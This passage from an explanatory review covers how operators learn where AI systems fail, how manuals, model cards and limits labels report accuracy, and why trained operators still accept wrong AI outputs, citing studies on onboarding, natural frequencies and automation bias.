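Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 150 people, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people worked through nine examples chosen by the new method, 50 learned from examples selected with LIME, and 50 had no teaching. In the test, the taught groups could reread their own rules but had to decide whether to hand each question to the AI without seeing its answer. The untaught group saw the AI's answers, which gave it an advantage.

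Of the 50 people who learned by the new method, 25 wrote accurate rules about the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question. One rule that was too broad was "AI is good at people", when the AI was good only at questions about a specific group, such as musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. Of the 50 people who learned from the LIME examples, 14 wrote accurate rules.

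Teaching made almost no difference to how closely people's answers matched the right ones. The average score was 58.2 out of 100 with the new method and 57.6 without teaching. People who had written accurate rules scored 62.8, and those who had not scored 53.5. This gap is weak evidence that the rules helped, because people who write accurate rules may be more careful readers. On questions they answered themselves, people with accurate rules scored 73.9 and the others 60.6. On questions they handed to the AI, where knowing its weaknesses should have helped most, the scores were 53.4 and 50.0. Even among people who had written down the right rule, nearly half of the questions they handed over were on a topic where the AI always failed.

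### Putting the rules into words

Since half the learners had failed to describe the error regions, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software write the descriptions. Their method has five steps:

1. Record people's decisions without the model, and record when they rely on it if they have it.
2. Convert each case into a list of numbers, using a network that gives similar numbers to images and texts with similar meanings.
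3. Search for a region of similar cases where one action, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would correct the most mistakes that people currently make. The region must be neither tiny nor huge, and most of its cases must call for the same action.
4. Give a language model captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, and ask it to describe the difference.
5. Find the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, show both to the language model, and ask for a better description. Repeat this several times.

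One region consisted of photographs of highways at night without any cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars, because the captions listed only what was in the picture. The software then found a photograph of a busy city street at night that fitted this description too well, and the language model wrote a new one. After another round, the description specified an uncongested highway.

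In each lesson, the learner judges a case and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description of the region, the recommended action, how accurate people and the AI are there, and a gallery of further examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, with 50 people in each group, participants decided whether blurred street photographs showed a traffic light. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which also explained its answers in a sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

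| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Same, with live recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Live recommendations, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights from 77.2% to 82.6%, a statistically significant gain. It is less clear that the method of finding regions caused the gain. Another group practised on examples from regions found by an older method, with feedback but no descriptions, and reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no lessons, but the 2.2-point gap between the older and new methods could also easily be due to chance. Practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

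The lessons had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. People alone were 20 percentage points less accurate than the AI, so there were probably few groups of questions on which they could do better by ignoring it. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, so people already had a cue to think for themselves. Showing the rules as recommendations during the task gave no significant benefit on either task. On the multiple-choice questions, the group that saw these recommendations without the lessons was the least accurate of the groups using the AI.

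Everyone in these experiments, including people who had no lessons, first read a card with basic facts about the AI, which Mozannar and colleagues based partly on what the pathologists had asked for. For the traffic-light task, the card listed the AI's accuracy as 78% overall, 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 86% on images with none. The figures for different numbers of traffic lights are hard to use, because the person is trying to find out whether there are any. The card's figure of 83% for images with no cars is easier to use, because the person can check for cars before deciding.

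### Descriptions, general lessons and practice with failures

A simpler approach is to show a description of the error region whenever a case falls into it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people, who looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some had no AI, some had an AI they were told was 90% accurate, and others were also shown how accurate it was on particular kinds of case. Each person judged 30 cases, including ten from two kinds on which the AI did much worse than usual. The descriptions appeared only on those ten.

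Descriptions of where the AI fails could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on cases that had a description, and they relied on it more on cases that had none. The lack of a warning apparently reassured them, but this reassurance is useful only if developers have found the important kinds of failure. The benefit varied because some failures were obvious without a description, and people could not always work out the right answer even when they knew the AI was probably wrong. Their ratings of their trust in the AI and of its helpfulness did not change significantly.

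These people did not have to remember or recognise an error region, since the interface did both for them. This helps when software can detect the region automatically, for example from a patient's age. Training is more important for signs that only the operator notices.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend short, memorable descriptions that make clear what people should do. The descriptions should cover only common or serious failures, since people start to ignore messages that appear constantly. They also give two reasons why developers do not repair every failure they can describe: new training data may be expensive or hard to find, and retraining a model to fix one failure can cause others.

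In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to generate information about an AI's strengths and weaknesses automatically. The AI predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 and was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would be wrong. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by applying a series of rules, so they could show participants how accurate the AI was for "similar individuals".

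In one study, 272 people in five groups each worked through ten practice cases and 40 scored ones. People working alone were right on 78.0% of the scored cases. Those who saw the AI's predictions reached 79.0%, and those who were also told that it was 80% accurate reached 79.6%. Accuracy was 82.5% for people who saw the AI's confidence in each prediction and 81.5% for people who saw its accuracy for similar individuals. Only these last two groups did significantly better than people working alone.

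The assessment of strengths and weaknesses (accuracy for similar individuals) helped, but no more than an ordinary confidence score. Both also made people more likely to accept a wrong prediction when the displayed number was misleadingly high, as the researchers had arranged for half of the AI's mistakes. Relative to people who saw only the prediction, those who saw confidence had 2.8 times the odds of accepting it, and those who saw accuracy for similar individuals had 1.9 times the odds. When the number was rightly low, both groups had about 0.6 times the odds. Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy for similar individuals calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the differences between the two displays were not significant.

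People who saw the assessments did not report understanding the AI any better. This is not surprising, since the decision tree had 517 nodes, far too many for anyone to learn, and participants saw only a percentage. They never found out what made the individuals "similar". A sentence such as "the AI often underestimates the income of self-employed people", if true, would have given them something to remember.

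General lessons on machine learning are easy to reuse but do not show where a particular model fails. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, found that people who were already good at a task relied on a model more appropriately after an interactive tutorial about the specific model they were going to use. Tutorials did not change how people who were poor at the task relied on the model. A nurse who learns that models often fail on patients unlike those in their training data still needs to know which patients are unlike this model's training data, and how to examine them.

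Experiencing a failure may affect people's habits more than hearing that failures are possible. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, used a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked the software's later advice more thoroughly, although the training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking. Their study concerned the habit of checking, however, and the assembly-line experiment suggests that a few failures would not teach people a complicated error region.

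### Designing a course

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, argued that operators of automated weapons need expertise. As Puscas reports, he concluded from experience with systems such as the Patriot missile that automation operated by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Teaching the crew which button overrides the automation would not solve this problem, because the difficult part is recognising when to press it.

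Expertise requires an accurate mental model of the system, because operators without one tend to carry over habits from an older system. It also requires enough hours of training, and the operators' organisation has to decide how often to update that training. Puscas adds that introducing autonomous functions gradually lets operators learn when and how to take over.

A course should include ordinary cases so that operators see what the model does well. But if a model fails on 2% of cases, an operator who practises on 50 random ones has a 36% chance of seeing no failures. Instructors therefore have to select failures deliberately, along with similar cases that the model gets right. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Chandrasekaran and colleagues did this by hand for an AI that answered questions about pictures, and found that seven examples made people better at detecting its failures.

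Operators can also be misled by practice cases that include too many failures. If the model is wrong on half the cases, they may conclude that it is wrong half the time and reject good outputs at work. Telling them the real accuracy may not be enough. Mozannar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that stated accuracy affects trust at first but quickly loses its influence once people have watched the model. A course should therefore end with a longer session in which failures are about as rare as they are at work.

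Feedback is easier to give in a course than at work, where a nurse may never hear that she sent home a child with a broken wrist. Simulation lets operators rehearse dangerous failures and get feedback without harming anyone, using the same displays and time limits they will face later. According to Puscas, operators who work with an AI system as a team will increasingly need to train with it. Matthew Johnson, whom she interviewed, compared such training to how surgical teams learn to coordinate closely.

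Any schedule for refresher training is largely a guess. The two onboarding studies by Mozannar and his colleagues tested people right after the lessons, so they did not measure what people remember a month later. An organisation can find out how often its operators need refreshers by repeating a short test at intervals, then schedule sessions before performance drops. Updating the model is another reason to retrain operators, since it may move the error regions. Even with regular refreshers, operators will find it hard to stay alert for failures that rarely happen.

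### A lesson on low light

Suppose a guard at a freight yard watches cameras using an image classifier that labels each picture "person" or "nobody". The developers test the classifier on 1,000 pictures. It is right on 95% of the 900 well-lit ones but only 65% of the 100 dark ones, which break down as follows.

| Dark pictures | Output "person" | Output "nobody" |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is there (50) | 20 | 30 |
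| Nobody is there (50) | 5 | 45 |

In the dark, the classifier's "person" output is right in 20 of 25 cases and its "nobody" output in only 45 of 75, so the lesson should concentrate on "nobody". The yard also has a thermal camera, which shows body heat. If the guard uses it to check the 75 "nobody" pictures and judges 68 of them correctly, she and the classifier together are right on 20 + 68 = 88 of the 100 dark pictures, compared with 65 if she accepts every output.

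The developers define the error region as "average brightness below 40 on a scale from 0 to 255", which no guard can judge by eye. They need a sign that guards can see, such as whether the fence posts are visible. Before teaching it, they should ask several guards to sort the test pictures by this sign and then recalculate the error rates. If the guards disagree, or if the errors no longer cluster in the pictures they call dark, the sign is too vague to teach.

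The lesson could then go like this:

1. The guard sees a dark picture with the output "nobody" and decides whether to accept it.
2. She learns that a man was crouching by the fence, and sees him in the thermal picture.
3. She sees a floodlit picture taken at night and a daytime picture of someone in black clothes, both of which the classifier labelled correctly. The floodlit picture keeps her from concluding that it fails whenever it is night, and the daytime picture from concluding that it fails on dark clothing.
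4. She writes down what she thinks the rule is and compares it with the instructor's: "If you cannot make out the fence posts, the software misses three people out of five. Check the thermal camera before you accept 'nobody'."
5. She practises on 20 new pictures in random order. Six are dark and show a person whom the classifier missed, four are dark with right outputs, and ten are well lit, some of them at night. She gets feedback after each picture and repeats the ones she got wrong.
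6. She works through a simulated shift of 200 pictures with failures at their usual rate, and gets feedback only at the end.

In the simulated shift, about 15 pictures should be dark and labeled "nobody" by the classifier, and about six of these should show somebody it missed. The instructor can count how many of the 15 the operator checked and how often she rejected correct outputs on well-lit pictures. If she checks everything, she has learned to distrust the classifier but not where it fails. If she checks only the pictures that resemble the crouching man, her rule is too narrow, and she needs more varied examples.

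A month later she does a shorter simulated shift with new pictures, so she cannot succeed by remembering the old ones. Meanwhile, the company should consider putting up more lamps, which would shrink the error region.

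## What should manuals and labels tell people who are not specialists?

The rule about the fence posts is short enough to print on a card beside the guard's screen. A guard who joins after the course, or who took it a year ago, may have only that card and the manual to rely on. Most standard documents about learned systems are written for other readers, and a guard would find little in them to use.

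### Who each document is for

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a standard set of questions about a dataset, such as what it contains, how its creators gathered it and which uses they recommend. Datasheets are meant for the people who create datasets and the people who choose them. Creators should read the questions before collecting data and write the answers themselves, because the questions are also meant to make them think. A datasheet for the wrist software's training images could show that almost none came from children, but the nurse would still have to infer that the software fails on children, and she would not know how often.

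*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to the trained model. A model card is a one- or two-page record of the model's version, intended uses, test data and performance. Developers should break the results down by groups of people, equipment and environment, which comes close to listing the error regions. The card also has a section, inspired by warning labels on food and toys, on uses the developers advise against. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

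Mitchell and colleagues' intended readers include developers, policymakers, organisations choosing a product and people affected by a model, but not the person who operates the finished product. A model card also describes only the model, while a nurse uses a product in which the hospital may have changed the alarm threshold or added a second reading by a radiologist. She cannot learn from the card what to do when the screen shows a warning.

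The "Model Facts" label is meant for clinicians. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes how it came about at Duke University. A team there had built a model that predicted, at admission, which patients would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss palliative care early. Someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. The team then recalled an earlier model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Their risk was low because hospitals had sent them to intensive care, so a doctor who used that model for triage might withhold the treatment that had protected them.

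The label fits on one page and resembles the product information for a drug. It gives the model's name, version and location, a summary, its performance, directions for use and warnings. The sample label, for a model that predicts sepsis, warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with results from its own patients.

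Sendak and colleagues wrote that their layout needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. Duke's innovation institute nevertheless makes such labels for its own projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. There is still little evidence that they work. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the label or its table of performance figures.

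Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts, and showed them a model card, a Model Facts label and a completed checklist for research papers. The participants liked the model card least and the first page of the label most, but considered none of the three sufficient. The label did not give the number of patients in the training data or say which patients the developers had excluded, so a clinician could not judge whether a new patient resembled those in the training data. The sample was small, and everyone saw the documents in the same order, which may have affected their preferences.

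In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) tested whether people knew where to look for information in a product's instructions for use. They turned the 12 kinds of information that EU law requires for high-risk systems into short section titles. They then asked 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers where they would look for the answers to 24 questions, with each person answering two. For 15 of the questions, no section got more than half of the choices. Only 44% chose the most popular section for finding out whether there were patients who should not use the device. People agreed much more about where to find out whether a person oversees the device, with 71% choosing the same section. The participants saw only titles, so the study does not show whether they would have understood the text.

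### What current documents leave out

Many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a public website where other companies find models to build into products. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), over 60% of the models there have no model card and fewer than 15% have a reported accuracy. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 models that did have cards. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture and gave evaluation metrics, but only about 60% mentioned uses the developers advised against. *ES-Trace* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 32,111 cards by Liang and colleagues, which found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those most often left incomplete.

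Even these figures may make the documents look better than they are. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) warns that counting completed fields can overestimate the quality of what is in them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what others measured. Most operators will never visit Hugging Face, but missing information there can still affect them, because a manufacturer who builds on one of these models cannot pass on limits that nobody recorded.

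Public documents on medical products have similar gaps. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 168 devices with learned components. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that fewer than a fifth of the public summaries gave complete figures for how often the device detected the condition and how often it raised false alarms, and that 15.5% reported the patients' race or ethnicity. Manuals may contain more than these summaries, but *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a 2026 study from a European network, also reports that clinicians lack relevant information from manufacturers.

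*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, also from 2026, examined 20 products approved in Japan. For tests of the software on its own, none of the manufacturers reported the patients' sex, age and ethnicity in full, and for 16 products they gave only the number of cases. One manufacturer did, however, report separate results for different makes of scanner. Its software found 69% of lung nodules on Siemens scans and 67% on Philips scans, but marked an average of 2.9 false nodules per patient on Siemens scans and 1.5 on Philips scans. A radiologist who moves to a hospital with different scanners could use that information immediately.

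### Turning a performance measure into a usable statement

Suppose a brochure states that a screening program has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of ill people for whom the program raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of healthy people for whom it does not. A nurse responding to an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are right, which also depends on how common the disease is. If 10,000 people take the test and 1% of them are ill, the program would be expected to raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms would be right.

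| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 (about 15%) are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of people who are ill, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, the same program would give 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones per 10,000 patients, so two in three would be correct. No single printed figure suits both places, which is a good reason for each hospital to have its own label.

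The statement is easier to use if it describes the operator's own week. For a ward that screens 200 people a week, 1% of whom are ill, a label could read: "Expect about 12 alarms a week, of which about 2 are right. The program misses about one ill patient every five weeks, so keep examining people who look unwell." The writer needs to know the alarm threshold in use, the error rates at that threshold, how common the disease is on the ward and how many people the ward screens.

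Sendak and colleagues point out that the AUC gives a clinician who receives an alert no guidance on what to do. A clinician whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be bad if its balance between missed cases and false alarms was wrong for the question at hand.

Some models estimate a quantity instead of choosing a label. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, almost all participants understood an error rate, but many struggled with the margin of error of a model that estimated house prices. It might help to write "for nine houses in ten, the sale price was within £20,000 of the estimate", because this counts cases, as an error rate does.

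### Do counts and tables help readers?

Counts such as "90 of 585 alarms" are natural frequencies. They all come from one group of people, so readers can see how rare the disease is. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced physicians read the percentages for a bowel cancer test and estimated the chance that a patient with a positive result had cancer. The right answer was about 5%, but their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. When another 24 physicians got the same information as natural frequencies, 16 found the right answer.

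Most people get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong, even when the numbers are given as natural frequencies (counts of cases) instead of probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In the paper's own study, many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation. Doctors also struggle with percentages. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026), 30 physicians and 56 students answered eight problems of this kind. Between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students.

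Training can help, though perhaps not because of natural frequencies alone. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly worked out what a positive mammogram meant before training, and 87% did after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. But Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* that a 15-minute video on natural frequencies was no more effective overall than one on the usual formula for conditional probability. Right after watching, the two groups of medical students answered 87% and 86% of questions correctly. A month later, among students with no earlier training in the subject, those who had learned natural frequencies scored 75%, compared with 59% for those who had learned the formula.

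In nearly all this research, people have to do a calculation. Whoever writes a label can do it once and print "about 15 of every 100 alarms are right", so that operators don't have to.

Layout also affects how well people understand the information. A fact box is a short table of the benefits and harms of different options, usually with and without a treatment. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, randomly assigned 2,305 UK residents to read either a fact box or the same information as text. The fact box group answered more questions correctly, by 0.39 standard deviations, so the average reader of the box did better than roughly 65% of those who read the text. The advantage held at all levels of education and skill with numbers. Six weeks later, the fact box group remembered only slightly more (0.12 standard deviations), so operators need the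 sheet in front of them while they work. The format made no difference to which treatment people would recommend or how much they trusted the information. The trial concerned antibiotics and flu vaccines, and a table about software errors might work less well.

### Describing the kinds of error

Two programs that search emails for meeting requests could each be wrong on 20 of 100 messages. One misses 18 requests and wrongly flags two ordinary messages, while the other misses two requests and wrongly flags 18 ordinary messages. Both are 80% accurate, but somebody who relied on the first would miss a lot of meetings.

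*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) studied two versions of an email assistant that detects meeting requests. The versions were equally accurate but made different mistakes. According to *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), people in that study who expected fewer false alarms thought the assistant less accurate, and accepted it less, than people who expected fewer missed requests. A false alarm in an email program takes only a glance to check, so the preference might be reversed for software that stops a factory. A label should therefore report false alarms and misses separately.

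People also judge an error by whether they can imagine making it themselves. In *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed 15 people with a background in machine learning who had reviewed the outputs of image classifiers. The participants thought it less serious to mistake a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane. Heuer and Breiter suggest that designers could convey a system's accuracy through the types of error it makes. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that ratings of a simulated AI also depended on whether its failure to detect a person was plausible.

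Examples of typical errors would make a label more concrete, but they can also make a system look safer than it is. Failing to detect a person in dark clothes beside the track at dusk may seem understandable, but a train that hits the person does just as much harm. Operators are also least likely to catch errors that seem plausible. A label with examples should therefore also state how often each kind of error happens and what it can lead to.

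### Expectations, warnings and names

Operators form expectations before they see any output. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with help from AI advisers of low, medium or high accuracy. When nobody told them the accuracy, they overestimated it for the low- and medium-accuracy advisers but not for the high-accuracy one. They gave these estimates at the end, so their earlier decisions may have influenced the estimates. Still, a statement of accuracy seems most useful for less accurate products, and the manufacturers of those products have the least reason to print one.

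Kocielnik and colleagues tried three ways of setting expectations before people used the email assistant: a gauge showing its accuracy, examples of how it recognised a meeting request, and a control for adjusting how readily it marked messages. These techniques made people more willing to accept an imperfect assistant. Greater acceptance is useful for the company selling the assistant, but an operator who accepts a product can still follow its wrong outputs.

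A participant in the *EUCA* study thought users should see performance figures before first use and did not need them repeated each time. Mingels and colleagues' interviewees wanted the information to be always available, preferably inside the software, with a summary first and details for those who want them. They expected their own colleagues to skip or forget disclaimers. Nobody measured what those colleagues read, but it is risky to rely on busy people reading every page of a manual.

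Some of the AI experts wanted the software to refuse patients outside the tested group, or at least to show a pop-up. The clinicians were divided. Several feared that staff would tire of pop-ups, and one argued that the doctor should decide because some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. A refusal seems easier to justify when the tests included no similar patients than when a patient is two years over the age limit. The experts also admitted that developers without clinical training struggle to judge which limitations matter, so a hospital should have clinicians help write the warnings.

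Many chatbots display a notice that they "can make mistakes". This does not help users decide which answers to check, and general warnings had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments. "Check every dose against the formulary" is a better warning because a nurse can follow it and her manager can see whether she did.

Even people who never open the manual see a product's name. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers that gave the names of five driver-assistance systems, without the makes of car or any description. Asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, such as "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Super Cruise", the figure was 33% or lower, although Super Cruise was the only one designed for hands-free driving. The survey measured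 beliefs rather than driving, and some people may have recognised Tesla's name for its system. The results still suggest that a name can mislead drivers about what a system does.

### A specimen limits sheet

The system and all the figures in the sheet below are invented. The system is a camera above a recycling plant's sorting belt that marks items containing lithium batteries, which can catch fire when crushed.

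The counts can also help the sorter notice a failure. The system marks about 200 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.4 minutes. If marks come at random, the chance that any one wait exceeds 20 minutes is e^(−20/2.4), or about 0.02%. With about 200 waits per shift, one that long should occur by chance only about once in 20 shifts, so the sorter has good reason to check the camera.

| BATTERY MARKER | Belt 2 only (invented example) |
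|---|---|
| Task | Marks items that seem to contain a lithium battery. It does not look for gas canisters or other fire hazards. |
| Tested conditions | Dry household waste, normal belt speed, all lamps on. In a shift of 20,000 items, about 50 contain a battery. The system marks 40 of them and misses 10. It also marks 160 harmless items, so one mark in five is right. |
| Known failures | Batteries sealed inside toys, shoes or greeting cards: it misses 8 out of 10. It often marks bars of soap by mistake. |
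| Untested conditions | Wet waste, waste from businesses, electric bicycle batteries, higher belt speeds. Sort as if the system were switched off. |
| Signs of failure | The picture on the screen is blurred, or there has been no mark for 20 minutes while the belt was full. |
| What to do | Marked item: take it off the belt with tongs and put it in the sand bin, even if it looks harmless. No mark: still take off every toy, shoe or card that could light up or make a sound. Sign of failure: stop the belt, call the shift leader, and sort by hand until the camera works again. |

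## Why do trained and warned operators still accept wrong outputs, and what reduces it?

A sorter at the recycling plant who has memorized the sheet listing the system's limits can still let a musical greeting card go past in the seventh hour of a shift. A new colleague who has never read the sheet might miss the same card. Telling them both that the system overlooks greeting cards would help only the new colleague, because the first sorter already knows it.

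To act on a known limit, an operator has to remember it at the right moment, notice that it applies to the present case, find evidence against the output, and step in while there is still time. After a mistake, a manager can often tell whether the operator didn't know the limit or failed to act on it by promptly asking her what the system does badly. If she answers correctly, repeating the lesson will probably not prevent the next mistake.

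### Drivers who knew and still crashed

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 Volvo Cars employees on a test track. Each was told to supervise a car that steered itself almost perfectly behind another car for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved, revealing a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. In two of the three experiments the automation did not brake for the obstacle, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit it.

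Sixty of those 76 had taken a half-hour class, most of them between a day and two weeks earlier. They learned that the car did not detect objects on the road, and watched a video in which the driver had to brake or steer around one. Sixteen of them (27%) still crashed, as did five (31%) of the 16 people who had only read a two-page manual. The class did not solve the problem, though with so few people the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

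Reminders to pay attention did change where people looked. Without them, 11 of 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the next experiment, which added reminders and fuller instructions, nobody looked away for that long. Half the drivers who took the class also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30.

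Of the 16 drivers who crashed after the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Across both experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others. One driver explained that the car "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". Half an hour of faultless driving seems to have outweighed what the class taught them. Looking away still played a part, since 38% of those who crashed after the class glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle.

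The drivers knew they were in a study, had test leaders in the car, and met an obstacle that did not look like a real car, so the 28% figure is not an estimate of what happens on public roads. But the experiment separates knowing about a limit from acting on it unusually well, because the drivers had heard about this specific limit.

### Rarity, effort and lost skill

People miss rare things more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

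Suppose operators miss a model's errors at the same rates, 16% when the model is wrong on 10% of its outputs and 30% when it is wrong on 1%. Reducing the model's error rate from 10% to 1% would then reduce the number of missed errors from 16 to 3 in every 1,000 outputs. The better model is still safer, but having somebody check it is less valuable, which matters if a hospital or an army has justified using the system on the basis of that check.

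Operators may also look less closely where a machine has flagged nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

Checking also takes effort, as the maze experiments on explanations showed, and so does disagreeing. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person judged ten figures, but the researchers scored only the last seven, of which four were wrong and three were right. Some people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one,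 while others only had to click "incorrect".

The extra work of supplying a correction led people to reject fewer figures, whether wrong or right. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68% compared with 66%), because they also left more of the right figures alone. Accepting more figures could still be dangerous where a missed error does more harm than a needless correction.

A larger and more certain reward had reduced overreliance in the mazes, but a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because people were already trying. They caught 82% of errors that looked like slips in copying a number, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Beck and colleagues had no group working without the AI, so they could not tell how many of the missed errors were due to its suggestions.

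Operators' own skills may also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a signal that needs confirming, because the study compared two periods instead of assigning patients at random. The centres' rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also below the earlier unaided rate. Since AI raised detection in randomised trials, the patients or the workload had probably changed too, and the true loss of skill may be smaller than the six-point drop.

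*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) studied 78 professional video annotators who worked alone, with a restrained AI that made few false suggestions, or with a zealous AI that missed little. Working with the restrained AI harmed annotators' unaided work after the AI was removed. Which habits people lose may therefore depend on which part of the job the AI has been doing for them.

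### Does expertise protect people?

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were right on ten practice images and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. The table gives the percentage of images that radiologists rated correctly.

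| Experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. It is uncertain how much of the fall was due to the AI because, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not test the radiologists without it. The small study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made that comparison on brain scans that the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

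*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured how often experts abandoned a correct answer after seeing an AI's. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In another 29, the AI's estimate led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

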